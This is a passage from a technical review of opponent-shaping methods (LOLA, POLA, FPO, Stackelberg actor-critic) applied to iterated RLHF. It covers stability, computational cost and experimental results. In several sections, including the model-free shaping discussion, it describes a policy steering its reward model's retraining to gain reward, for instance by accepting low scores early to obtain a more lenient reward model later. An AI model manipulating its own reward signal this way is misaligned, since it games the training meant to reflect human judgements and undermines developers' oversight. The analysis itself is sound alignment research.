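Large neural networks present another difficulty. Many parameter settings can fit the same data, which makes the derivative of the best parameters ambiguous, as Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2024) explain in *Functional Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning*. They differentiate the best-fitting function instead, and only then use neural networks to approximate it and a second function needed for the gradient. Squared error is strongly convex in a model's predictions under mild conditions, even when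 it is not convex in the weights.

This approach suits reward models in principle, because the policy responds to the reward model's scores and not to its weights, but applying it would require an extension. In the formulation of Petrulionyte and colleagues, the outer variable changes the loss on each example while the data distribution stays fixed, whereas a policy changes how often each example appears.

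### The constant that comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry loss also leaves the overall level of each prompt's scores undetermined, because it depends only on the differences between them. An unregularised fit therefore has no unique best set of scores, and H is not invertible. If raters prefer B to A 80 per cent of the time, scores of 0 for A and 1.39 for B fit as well as 10 and 11.39, but a policy that gives each answer half the time has an average score of 0.69 with the first pair and 10.69 with the second.

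A regulariser can select one of these solutions, but which one depends on the parameterisation. A single gradient step also changes the level of the scores in a way that depends on their scales. In the earlier pairwise example, LOLA pushed towards the worse answer, B, harder than a naive policy would whenever B made up less than a quarter of the outputs. If the table stores only A's score with c = 3, that threshold rises to 45 per cent, because each comparison that A wins now raises A's score by nine times as much, which makes such comparisons more valuable to the policy.

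When we subtract the reference answer's score, as in the earlier remedy, anticipation discourages B whatever the two scales are, but the scales still affect how strongly it does so.

### A proximal reward model

Ordinary RLHF already has something like POLA's outer penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the KL distance from a reference policy as the most popular regulariser. Gauthier and colleagues note that practical systems can use the previous round's policy as the reference, which makes the penalty close to POLA's. Ordinary RLHF lacks a matching penalty on the reward model's behaviour.

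For pointwise labels, a proximal reward model would choose the parameters φ′ that minimise

L(θ, φ′) + (β_in/2) · E_ref[(r_φ′(y) − r_φ(y))²],

where E_ref is an average over a fixed reference set of outputs. The policy would then differentiate through this minimisation instead of through one gradient step. Two reward models that can express the same scoring functions, and start with the same scores, would give the policy the same incentive, provided the best new scores are unique.

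Suppose the reference set in the two-answer example contains each answer once and β_in = 2. The bad answer's new score is 1.5/(1 + q), where q is its share of the policy's outputs. The anticipating policy settles at q ≈ 0.22 for any scale c. If the reference set were drawn from the current policy, the bad answer's share would multiply the fitting loss and the penalty equally. Its score would then fall to 1 at any positive q, and the shaping term would vanish. The choice of reference set therefore determines how much influence the policy has. The penalty also doesn't directly constrain outputs outside the set, so their scores could still change sharply.

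For a reward model trained on comparisons, the penalty should not count a change that adds the same constant to every score for a prompt. It could measure changes in predicted preferences or in score margins. These options differ when the predicted preference is already close to 100 per cent. Raising a margin from 5 to 10 moves the predicted preference only from 99.3 to 99.995 per cent, so a penalty on preferences would barely change, yet the policy would gain five points. A penalty on margins more directly limits the policy's gain.

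An invariant prediction can still be wrong. If developers keep retraining the reward model with ordinary gradient steps, its scores will follow those steps and not the proximal objective. To match the prediction, they would need to retrain with the proximal objective too. This would also allow comparisons between rounds when the weights are not continuous from one round to the next. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, the reward model starts from a stored checkpoint with a new, random prediction head. The distance between the old and new weights then means little, but the two models' scores on a reference set remain comparable.

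No published work appears to have trained a policy to anticipate a reward model with such a penalty. Petrulionyte and colleagues tested their functional method on instrumental regression, a technique for estimating causal effects, and on reinforcement learning, but not on RLHF. *Non-Stationary Functional Bilevel Optimization* (2026) extends functional gradients to problems that change over time, a setting closer to repeated retraining.

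Other opponent-shaping methods don't use the opponent's parameters. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes an earlier method, LOQA, which assumes that the opponent chooses actions according to their estimated values and differentiates through those values. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) shapes the opponent through its beliefs. Neither approach transfers directly to a reward model, because a reward model doesn't choose actions. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* also reproduced LOQA's prisoner's dilemma result in only one of three runs with the published settings and in none of three with the released code's settings.

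## When does the anticipated update make training unstable or too costly?

Anticipating the other learner's update can stabilise training when the look-ahead rate is low but destabilise it when the rate is high. Both effects appear in the game with losses xy and −xy, where two naive learners spiral outwards at any learning rate. A reward model that learns to distinguish the policy's outputs from reference data creates nearly the same game. With ordinary reward models, the more common obstacle is the extra computation, because the exact steering term requires quantities that standard RLHF doesn't compute.

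### Damping and overshoot

In the game with losses xy and −xy, the first LOLA player's gradient is y + 2αx. The ordinary gradient is y, and the LookAhead and shaping terms add αx each. The second player's gradient is −x + 2αy. The ordinary gradients push the players around the origin, while the added terms pull them straight towards it. One joint step multiplies their squared distance from the origin by

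(1 − 2α²)² + α² = 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴.

At α = 0.5, each step halves the squared distance to the origin. At higher rates, the pull makes the players overshoot the origin, and above α ≈ 0.87 they end each step further from it than they began. The table gives the factor for several rules.

| Rule used by both players | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.81 | 2 | 5 |
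| LookAhead | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1 | 13 |
| LOLA | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 2 | 53 |
| Linear consistent rule | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Willi and colleagues prove that LOLA and SOS diverge for α above 1. Their proof covers any strength of shaping between LookAhead and full LOLA, so SOS cannot prevent divergence by scaling the shaping term down. For α between 0.87 and 1, whether SOS converges depends on where it starts. At α = 0.9, with its distance constant b at 0.5 or below, SOS converges if it starts within a distance b of the origin, where shaping is mostly switched off, and diverges if it starts further out.

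The linear consistent rule converges for any α because, as α grows, its step approaches (−x, −y), the step that lands on the origin. COLA can learn such a rule, but so far only for very small problems. Willi and colleagues trained its networks for 120,000 steps on games with two parameters in total. They leave deep reinforcement learning and generative adversarial networks to future work.

In experiments on matching pennies, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge at high look-ahead rates, while COLA converged faster than at low rates. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. At high rates, Taylor LOLA and SOS crashed, but exact LOLA swerved. A linear approximation of the loss can therefore produce bad updates when the anticipated response is large. In the game with losses xy and −xy, the approximation is exact, so the divergence comes from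 overshoot instead.

In iterative RLHF, only the policy anticipates the other learner's update, and the reward model moves second. Suppose the policy controls x with learning rate a, the reward model controls y with learning rate η, and the policy predicts η correctly. A naive policy then circles the origin if the rates are not too large. A LOLA policy converges if aη is below 0.8 and diverges if it is above. Developers could therefore restore stability by lowering the policy's learning rate, without changing how they retrain the reward model.

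Regularisation also matters, because it pulls each learner towards a resting point. Letcher and colleagues derive a limit on the learning rate α from the eigenvalues u ± iv of the matrix that governs learning near a fixed point, where u measures damping and v measures rotation. The players converge locally if α is below 2u/(u² + v²) for every eigenvalue. One of the games that Willi and colleagues use has losses ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy, which give u = 1 and v = 10 for naive learners. Naive learners then need α below about 0.02, while the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.087 for two LOLA learners. If the coupling is 1 instead of 10, the limits are 1 for naive learners and about 0.78 for LOLA. Anticipation therefore widens the safe range when rotation dominates but narrows it when the learners' own losses already supply enough damping. In RLHF, the KL penalty and the reward model's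 weight decay can supply some of this damping.

### What sets the effective rate for a reward model

With a real reward model, the size of the response depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the curvature of the fitting loss. In a direction with curvature c, k gradient steps at rate η move the parameters by the initial gradient times

[1 − (1 − ηc)ᵏ]/c.

This factor acts as α. It equals η after one step, grows at first in proportion to k, and approaches 1/c with full retraining, provided that ηc is below 2. With η = 0.1, twenty steps give a factor of 1.28 where the curvature c is 0.5 and 1.98 where c is 0.01. Full retraining raises these to 2 and 100. A policy can therefore have its largest influence in directions where the fitting loss is nearly flat, although the reward model may take thousands of steps to respond fully there.

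Full retraining also changes the stability condition. Suppose the reward model has the loss −xy + ½cy², so its best response is y = x/c, and the policy minimises xy. A naive policy has the gradient x/c and converges if its learning rate is below 2c. A policy that includes the steering term minimises x²/c, which has the gradient 2x/c, so it converges only if its learning rate is below c. With c = 0.01 and a policy learning rate of 0.015, each round halves the naive policy's distance from the optimum but doubles the distance of the policy with steering. The steering term here equals the ordinary gradient, so including it has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

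### Discriminators as reward models

An ordinary reward model's training loss doesn't depend on whether the policy scores high or low, but a discriminator's does. The discriminator learns to separate the policy's outputs from reference data, such as answers written by people, so an output's label depends on its source. The policy scores well when the discriminator mistakes its outputs for reference data.

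*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training of this kind for a policy that allocates resources in response to another component's incentives. The objective follows generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator learns to tell expert decisions from the policy's, and the policy learns to make its decisions hard to distinguish from the expert's. An additional entropy term favours varied decisions by the policy and provides some damping, but the policy and discriminator have strictly opposed goals in the rest of the objective.

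A simple constructed example reduces to the game with losses xy and −xy. Suppose the policy's outputs are numbers with average x, the reference data have average 0, and the discriminator scores an output z as yz. If the discriminator minimises the policy's average score minus the reference data's average score, its loss is xy and the policy's is −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the policy's average matches the reference data's and the discriminator no longer separates the two. Training the discriminator with the usual logarithmic loss adds some damping, because spread in the data adds curvature to that loss. The damping weakens if the policy's outputs become very similar to one another.

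Letcher and colleagues ran the closest test of anticipation in a game of this kind when they trained a generative adversarial network on a mixture of Gaussians. Each network had six layers of 384 units, and they estimated the distance from the true distribution with 25,600 samples. LOLA made faster progress at first, but by 6,000 to 8,000 iterations, SOS and consensus optimisation, a method designed for two-player zero-sum games, were slightly ahead. The researchers say this lead may be due to chance.

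Each method's learning rate was chosen by a grid search at iteration 8,000, so the comparison is between tuned methods and doesn't measure how wide a range of learning rates keeps each one stable. LOLA's later drift away from the correct distribution suggests that a rate that looks best in a short run may not be safe in a longer one.

Cycling can also occur without a discriminator. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward a policy, called the actor, will earn from each situation. Like a reward model, the critic learns from data that the actor produces, but its targets are returns instead of human labels. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-step problem in which an actor and a critic cycle when they update simultaneously, even if the critic learns faster. They converge when the critic responds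 fully and the actor accounts for that response.

### What the exact term costs

Standard RLHF needs only the reward model's scores, whereas LOLA's shaping reward, −η e(y)⟨∇r(y), ḡ⟩, also needs a gradient through the reward model for every sampled output. The inner product with the average gradient ḡ takes the place of the mixed second derivative of the reward model's loss and has to be estimated from a batch.

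The estimate is biased if the batch used to compute ḡ includes y, because the estimate then includes y's squared gradient length divided by the batch size. Suppose the inner product between two different outputs' gradients averages 1 per cent of that squared length. In a batch of 64, y's contribution adds about 1.6 per cent of the squared length, so the estimate is about two and a half times the correct value. Leaving y out of the average removes this bias, but the estimate is still noisy.

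Predicting the result of full retraining also requires H⁻¹ḡ. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian H has 10¹⁸ entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids storing them by approximating H⁻¹ḡ from a series of Hessian-vector products, which automatic differentiation can compute.

This method works poorly when the curvature varies greatly between directions. Suppose the true curvature in one direction is 0.0001, so the response there is 10,000 times the gradient. A sampling error of 0.00005 changes that factor to about 6,700 or 20,000, depending on the error's sign, and an error three times as large can make it negative. Prakash and colleagues report that critics' Hessians remain poorly conditioned even with regularisation. They blame unstable conjugate-gradient estimates for the poor results of earlier actor-critic methods that anticipated the critic. They raise the same objection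 to PARL, in which the reward model anticipates the policy.

Developers could instead differentiate through the reward model's actual training steps, a technique called unrolling. This needs no inverse and accounts for the real number of steps, but the software must keep a copy of the parameters from every step. At two bytes per parameter, 100 copies of a billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes. Prakash and colleagues also say that unrolled gradients have proved unstable in practice.

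Another problem is that the error e(y) depends on a label h(y), which nobody has collected yet for a new output. The reward model already predicts labels from existing ones, so substituting its prediction r(y) for h(y) makes the predicted error zero and removes the correction. A second model trained on the same labels would supply a correction only where its predictions differed from the first model's, and both models could make the same mistakes.

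### Approximating the reward model's response

The simplest way to fix a badly conditioned Hessian is to add a constant ρ to the curvature in every direction and use (H + ρI)⁻¹. If H has no negative curvature, this limits the response to 1/ρ times the gradient. When ρ is much larger than every curvature in H, this becomes LOLA's one-step rule with η = 1/ρ. Stronger damping makes the estimate more reliable but understates the policy's influence in flat directions.

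Prakash and colleagues use the Nyström method, which estimates H from a random sample of k of its columns:

Ĥ = C W⁻¹ Cᵀ.

C contains the sampled columns, and W is the k-by-k block of entries where those columns cross the matching rows. With a damping constant ρ, inverting Ĥ + ρI then requires inverting only a k-by-k matrix. In directions orthogonal to the sampled columns, Ĥ is zero and the response is 1/ρ times the gradient. Applied to a reward model, the method would use estimated curvature in at most k directions and LOLA's one-step rule in all the others.

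Their proof shows that, with high probability, training takes polynomial time to reach a point that satisfies the necessary conditions for a local Stackelberg equilibrium. It assumes a linear critic and makes the critic's learning rate proportional to 1/κ and the actor's to 1/κ³, where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Ignoring constants, the actor's learning rate at κ = 100 would be 10,000 times smaller than the critic's. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for a badly conditioned model, even though the Nyström step, unlike conjugate gradient, doesn't need more computation as κ rises.

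First-order influence estimates leave out curvature altogether. Gauthier and colleagues make these estimates with two versions of FPO. The relaxed version requires one score gradient for each output, while the lookahead version requires only a second score.

Penalty methods also avoid the inverse. In *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) study problems in which a reward designer leads and a policy follows. They point out that the usual formula for the follower's response assumes that the follower's loss is strongly convex, but a policy's loss, its negative return, is not even convex. They therefore let the leader choose both players' parameters and subtract a penalty from the leader's objective, weighted by a constant μ, for any shortfall in the follower's performance. The algorithm uses only first derivatives.

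The same idea can be adapted to a policy that leads. The policy would maximise

J(θ, φ) − μ[L(θ, φ) − L(θ, φ*)]

over both θ and φ, where φ* is the reward model's best fit for θ. In practice, developers would keep two reward models. One fits the labels as well as it can, and the other gives up a little accuracy to raise the policy's average score. The policy's reward for an output is then its score from the second model plus μ times the amount by which the second model's loss on that output is lower than the first's.

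The earlier example, where both outputs share one score φ, provides a check. Output A has label 1, output B has label 0, and p is the share of A. The ordinary fit is φ = p, and the second model has φ = p + 1/μ. The extra reward is 1 − p − 1/(2μ) for A and −p − 1/(2μ) for B. These rewards differ by exactly 1 for any μ, which matches the full steering effect, and the calculation inverts no matrix.

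For losses that are not quadratic, the match is only approximate and improves as μ grows. But a larger μ also brings the two models closer together, so the method multiplies a small, noisy difference by a large number. Shen and colleagues face a related trade-off. With their penalty on lost value, the constant must grow in proportion to 1/δ to keep the follower within δ of its optimum, so making δ ten times smaller requires a constant ten times larger. Their alternative, based on the Bellman equation for optimal values, needs a constant proportional to 1/√δ, which grows only about 3.2 times for the same change in δ. The number of iterations rises with the constant in both cases. Their proofs do not cover the reversed order, which would still need labels for the policy's outputs.

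### Why the cheaper shaping methods do not transfer

Some shaping methods from research on games never differentiate through an opponent's parameter update. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024), for example, assumes that the opponent chooses each action b in situation s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, b)), where Q is the return the opponent expects from the action. The agent's behaviour affects those returns, so LOQA can differentiate the predicted action probabilities through them.

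This saves a lot of computation. On the same type of GPU, LOQA agents took two hours to train in the Coin Game, and POLA agents took eight. The LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators, and lost only 0.05 per step against an agent that always defected.

To apply LOQA to a reward model, a developer could treat each score as an action and the negative squared error as its value. Giving output y the score s would then have value −½(s − h(y))², where h(y) is the label for y. The policy cannot change this value, because the label does not depend on what else the policy produces, so LOQA's shaping term would be zero. A policy influences a reward model through parameters that several outputs share, but LOQA's model of the opponent omits those parameters.

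Advantage Alignment needs similar information. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) give its formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, where they apply it to a climate-investment simulation with, by default, five companies and three investors. Agent i replaces its ordinary advantage at time t with

Aⁱₜ + βγ Σ_{j≠i} (Σ_{k<t} γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aⁱₖ) Aʲₜ.

The inner sum is the total of agent i's past advantages, with older ones discounted by γ, and β sets the strength of shaping. If earlier steps went better than expected for agent i, the agent favours actions that now benefit the others. For example, if the past sum is 2, another agent's current advantage is 1 and βγ = 0.5, agent i adds 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 to its own current advantage. The formula works with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, continuous actions and more than two agents, which makes it far easier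 to scale than LOLA.

A reward model has no advantage to put into the formula. Even if a developer defined one, the inner sum would usually be empty, because language-model training typically treats each response as a separate one-step episode, with no past advantages to add up.

Model-free shaping, which learns the opponent's response from experience, needs no such quantities. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested it with copies of a two-billion-parameter model. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, and the opponent updated after each episode. The shaping agent saw the latest moves and a running count of past outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged 3.96 points per round and its opponent 0.10, while two ordinary learners averaged 1 each. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the moves so far did not produce the same effect, so the extra information alone does not explain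 the shaping agent's advantage.

The method could in principle transfer to a reward model, even one trained with Adam, stored data or restarts, but it would require many repeated updates instead of derivatives. Training took 200 to 300 epochs, or 1,000 to 1,500 opponent updates if each epoch is one trial. With a reward model, each update would be a round of retraining on fresh labels. By comparison, Meta's social-chat model went through 15 versions in 16 months. So many rounds would be practical only with simulated raters, and the policy would then learn to influence a reward model trained on the simulation's judgements instead of people's.

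Model-free shaping would also remove LOLA's restriction to one predicted step. A policy trained on its total score over several retraining rounds could accept low scores in early rounds to get a more generous reward model later. The published experiments are little guide to how easily a policy would learn this, because each action was a single token and every game had two players with two moves each.

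## What have experiments with anticipated reward models and critics shown?

Experiments show that correcting a policy's reward for the reward model's errors can keep the policy from exploiting them. The evidence that foresight produces this benefit is weaker. The most direct tests used foresighted policy optimization (FPO), in which Gauthier and colleagues add an estimate of the parameter-steering term to each output's reward, but the version that did best also had extra access to the labels. In older experiments, policies anticipated critics, which estimate future reward, and the results ranged from clear gains to none.

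### A small reward model

In the main controlled test, an output y is a list of ten numbers with a known true worth of

U(y) = 10 · exp(−0.2‖y − y*‖²).

The best output, y*, has 2.5 in its first two coordinates and 0 in the rest. An output at distance 1 from y* is worth 8.2, and one at distance 3 is worth 1.7. The labels equal true worth. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, and the reward model then trains on a buffer of the latest 50 outputs, 5 of which are new. A penalty on large values of y replaces the KL penalty.

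At first, a standard policy and a policy trained with relaxed FPO both moved towards the best output, y*. The standard policy then drifted away, while the FPO policy settled close to y*. Gauthier and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds and found the same difference on average.

Two changes also improved standard training without any foresight. Widening both of the reward model's hidden layers to 256 units, from about 1,400 parameters in total to about 69,000, largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping every labelled output, instead of only the latest 50, let the policy approach the best output even with the small reward model. Buffers of 1, 50 and 500 outputs did not reliably prevent the failure, perhaps because even 500 outputs cover only the last 100 iterations.

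The effect of the wider network is consistent with the earlier result that the steering term vanishes when a reward model fits every label exactly. It is less clear how far the remedy extends to language models. Their reward models have far more parameters, but human judgements of text are much harder to fit than a single smooth peak.

The comparison with standard training has a confound, because relaxed FPO's correction uses the true worth of every output that the policy tries. Rearranging the formula shows how much this matters. The policy's reward, apart from the penalty on large outputs, is

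(1 − k) · r(y) + k · U(y), with k = γ‖∇r(y)‖².

The policy therefore trains on a mixture of the reward model's score and true worth, whereas a standard policy has only the score.

In a simpler test, the reward model is linear and each output consists of 50 numbers, only three of which affect true worth. Over 300 iterations, the standard policy increasingly used the 47 irrelevant numbers and its true worth fell, while the FPO policy stayed close to the best output. But at the best output, ‖∇r(y)‖² is 12 and γ is 0.1, so k is 1.2. FPO's reward there gives true worth a weight of 1.2 and the score a weight of −0.2. FPO's success is weak evidence for foresight, because many methods would do well if they could use true worth at every step.

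A fairer comparison would give the standard method the same information, for instance by adding to the reward model's data the outputs tried during policy training and their labels. In the neural-network test, the policy takes 15 steps for every 5 new labels the reward model receives, so the difference in information could be large.

### A small language model

Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter language model from Meta, by adjusting a small set of added weights. For the reward model, they used a public one based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model, and trained only its final layer, which has fewer than a thousand weights.

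Each iteration used one prompt from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had five steps.

1. A frozen copy of the original Llama model wrote a reference answer.
2. The policy wrote eight candidate answers of at most 32 tokens each.
3. The algorithm chose the candidate with the highest score or, under FPO, the highest sum of score and correction.
4. The reward model trained on a comparison between the chosen candidate and the reference answer.
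5. The policy trained to make the chosen candidate more likely.

The run lasted 500 iterations. Both models accumulated gradients over four iterations before changing their weights, so each made about 125 updates.

The frozen Llama copy also supplied the labels, instead of human raters. The more probability it assigned to an answer's text, the higher the answer's value, and the Bradley–Terry formula converted the difference between two values into a preference probability. In this test, "true worth" therefore means how probable an answer is under the original model.

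For evaluation, the trained models answered TruthfulQA's 817 questions, many of which invite common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without being told which method had produced them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |
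| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 0.029 |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The p-values measure how surprising the results would be if the two models were equally likely to win each question that did not end in a tie. They do not account for differences between training runs. Gauthier and colleagues used one random seed, 42, for all their language-model runs, so a run with another seed could change the size or direction of the effect. This matters most for lookahead FPO, whose lead is small. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that FPO is worse, would give a p-value of 0.057. On the 59 questions classed as adversarial, lookahead FPO won 21 and lost 17, which is compatible with chance, while relaxed FPO won 43 and lost 13.

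Repeating the experiment would not be expensive. The whole pipeline took about ten hours on a laptop, with the judging done through an online service.

### Extra labels or foresight?

Relaxed FPO's larger lead is harder to interpret than lookahead FPO's, because relaxed FPO's correction requires the labeller's preference for each of the eight candidates. Over 500 iterations, relaxed FPO therefore used 4,000 comparisons to choose answers, whereas standard training used the 500 comparisons that trained the reward model. A candidate usually received a bonus if the labeller liked it more than the reward model predicted. The bonus could improve the choice of answers even if the reward model learned nothing from those answers.

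The labeller was a copy of the policy's starting point, so its preferences may have kept the relaxed policy close to the original model while standard training moved further away. The published comparisons do not include the original model, so it is unclear whether relaxed FPO made answers more truthful than they were before training or only reduced truthfulness less than standard training did.

Caution may also explain some of the wins. Gauthier and colleagues print ten selected questions with answers from all three models. In five of them, the relaxed policy's output is a refusal or a statement that it has no information. One of the five is a request to complete the name of the United Arab Emirates, which the standard policy completes correctly. The judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods, so a refusal could beat a wrong answer. Because the ten examples are not a random sample,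 they cannot show how often this happened.

Lookahead FPO is a cleaner test because it uses no additional labels. Gauthier and colleagues later used the labeller's preferences to check its estimates of the reward model's error on about 3,650 candidates. The estimates had the right sign 92.7 per cent of the time, and 99.6 per cent of the time for candidates with above-median errors. The last update therefore contained information about the remaining errors, at least in this run.

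However, an estimate with the correct sign is not always enough to choose the best answer. If the reward model overrates all eight candidates, the estimate also has to show which ones it overrates most. The lookahead correction changed the choice in 224 of the 500 iterations, so it affected training. A useful control would apply the same corrections in shuffled order, which would change a similar number of choices without using information about the errors.

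Neither version appears to have reduced general ability. On a sample of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, standard training scored 48.9 per cent, relaxed FPO 49.3 and lookahead FPO 49.0, with standard errors of about 0.9 points. Scores on ARC-Challenge, a science test, were 42, 40 and 42 per cent in the same order, but its 50 questions are too few to rule out a substantial loss.

### Which model should lead?

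Makar-Limanov and colleagues had already made the policy the leader in their 2024 method, STA-RLHF. Gauthier and colleagues did not compare FPO with it, so their results do not show whether FPO's explicit correction improves on STA-RLHF's nested gradient steps.

*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) compared the two possible orders directly. Its simulated robots learn to move by using a recording of an expert's states but not the expert's actions. The reward model learns to score the policy's behaviour 0 and the expert's behaviour a positive number k, and the policy learns to raise its score.

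When the policy is the leader, the reward model trains nearly to convergence on the current policy's behaviour, and then the policy takes a few steps. When the reward model is the leader, it changes more slowly and trains on behaviour from all earlier policies. The table gives final performance as a percentage of the expert's, with standard deviations over five runs of two million steps each.

| Robot | Policy as leader | Reward model as leader |
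|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 87.1 ± 16.1 | 99.3 ± 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 94.1 ± 3.6 | 101.1 ± 7.5 |
| Walker | 93.9 ± 0.7 | 93.2 ± 1.3 |
| Ant | 98.9 ± 1.8 | 93.2 ± 3.0 |
| Humanoid | 96.8 ± 3.3 | 94.5 ± 4.1 |

Neither order was consistently better. Both needed fewer interactions to learn than most of the earlier methods tested, but Sikchi and colleagues attribute this mainly to their loss function, the limited range of scores and the frequency of updates.

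The experiment does not test foresight in LOLA's sense. Sikchi and colleagues follow earlier work in leaving out the derivative of the follower's response, so "leader" and "follower" describe how often each model trains and on which data. A calculation suggests that the omission may matter little in this game. If the expert performs a behaviour with frequency ρ_E and the policy with frequency ρ, a fully fitted reward model gives it the score

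kρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ).

Suppose the expert performs two behaviours, A and B, equally often, while the policy performs A 80 per cent of the time and B the rest. With k = 1, A scores 0.38 and B scores 0.71. The slope of the policy's average score with respect to A's frequency is −0.33 if the policy treats the scores as fixed and −0.36 if it anticipates how they will change. In both cases, the policy settles at an even split.

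Sikchi and colleagues did find a difference when conditions changed during training. After 100,000 steps, they gave the hopping robot new demonstrations of hopping backwards. The method with the policy as leader adapted faster, because its reward model had no old comparisons to unlearn. The method with the reward model as leader adapted faster when they instead made the robot 20 per cent heavier.

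Gauthier and colleagues obtained their result with a full history of labels, but the labels never changed, so an old label was as accurate as a new one. The result may not hold if raters receive new guidelines, because old labels can then hinder the reward model, as the earlier demonstrations did when the robot's goal changed.

### A theorem about critics

Researchers can also test anticipation with critics, because the policy, here called the actor, trains on a critic's estimates much as it would on a reward model's scores.

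Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, calculated what an actor gains by anticipating a critic. An ordinary actor maximises the critic's estimates, but its designers want it to maximise actual reward. The difference between these objectives is the actor's average residual. An action's residual is

reward + discount × estimate for the next action − estimate for this action.

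If the residual is positive, the critic has underestimated the action relative to the reward and its own next estimate.

By the theorem, a leader's gradient, which accounts for the critic's best response, equals the true policy gradient for actual reward under three assumptions.

- The critic is a table with a separate entry for every combination of state and action.
- The critic's loss weights these combinations by how often the current actor visits them.
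- The actor can start in any state and gives every action a positive probability.

A one-step version, worked out here, shows why the theorem holds. Let q(a) be the critic's estimate for action a and r(a) the actual reward. There is no next action, so the residual is r(a) − q(a). Anticipating the critic's response adds exactly this residual to the actor's reward:

q(a) + [r(a) − q(a)] = r(a).

The critic's error cancels even if the critic has not converged. Earlier, a reward model with a free intercept produced the same cancellation, and the policy's reward became the label. In the two-answer example, with labels in place of actual rewards, the residuals add −1.5 to the naive policy's slope of +0.5. This gives a total slope of −1, which is the difference between the labels.

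The cancellation is less useful for a reward model. In a simulated control task, a critic's targets come from the reward that defines success, whereas a reward model's labels include the raters' mistakes. Fresh data are also harder to get for a reward model, since new labels require raters, while a simulator can supply new returns for every policy.

### Recovering the gradient in practice

Wen and colleagues tested two ways of using this result. Stackelberg actor-critic estimates the leader's gradient from samples. Residual actor-critic trains a second critic to predict the accumulated residuals and adds its estimates to the first critic's.

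Residual actor-critic and Stackelberg actor-critic were first tested in a grid of four rooms, with three runs per method. Residual actor-critic learned fastest and reached the highest return. One of two standard actor-critic methods came close to that return but needed over 150,000 more steps. Stackelberg actor-critic did no better than the other standard method.

Wen and colleagues attribute the weak result to bias in the sampled gradient. Software that differentiates a fixed batch leaves out the actor's effect on what enters the batch, as with LOLA and reward models. In a one-step problem, the residual does not otherwise depend on the actor's parameters, so the estimated correction would be zero.

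Their damping constant of 0.5 may also have contributed. In the exact formula for the tabular case, it scales each state-action pair's contribution to the correction by d/(d + 0.5), where d is the pair's share of visits. A pair with 1 per cent of visits keeps only about 2 per cent of its contribution.

They then added the two corrections to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, and tested them on three simulated control tasks with five runs each. The Stackelberg version performed about as well as ordinary SAC. The residual version learned with fewer samples on all three tasks and reached a higher final return on one. It became unstable unless they limited the size of the residuals. Part of its improvement over the usual form of SAC came from training the critic ten times per actor update, which also helped SAC without a correction. The residual version still did better than SAC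 when both had this extra training.

The method that worked best estimated the critic's error directly, without differentiating through the critic's response. Relaxed FPO is similar in that it also adds a measured error to the reward. Developers could build a closer counterpart by training a second reward model to predict e(y) and subtracting its predictions from the scores. They would still need labels containing information that the first reward model missed.

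### When anticipating a critic paid off

*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) reported better results for anticipation than Wen and his co-authors did. It cites LOLA, SOS and Zhang and Lesser's work as precedents and applies anticipation to an actor and its critic. The leader follows its total gradient, and the follower takes ordinary gradient steps.

The experiments tested three algorithms on simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making robots walk. The results depended on the algorithm.

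| Algorithm | Effect of making the actor an anticipating leader |
|---|---|
| Basic actor-critic | Equal or better returns, best when the critic took several steps per actor update |
| Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) | Clearly better on every task tested |
| SAC | Equal or better, but with a smaller difference |

In the pole-balancing task, an anticipating actor with one critic step per update did better than an ordinary actor with 80. This suggests that anticipation can sometimes replace much of the critic's training. But combining anticipation with several critic steps gave the best results on every task tested with the basic algorithm. Zheng and colleagues explain that the extra steps brought the critic's actual response closer to the best response the actor assumed. The same reasoning applies to a policy that expects its reward model to be fully retrained when developers take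 only a few training steps.

Zheng and colleagues also reversed the roles for DDPG and SAC, making the critic the leader that anticipates the actor. This did better than ordinary DDPG except on one walking task, but worse than making the actor the leader. They suggest that a critic is easier to anticipate because its squared-error loss usually has better-behaved curvature than the actor's objective.

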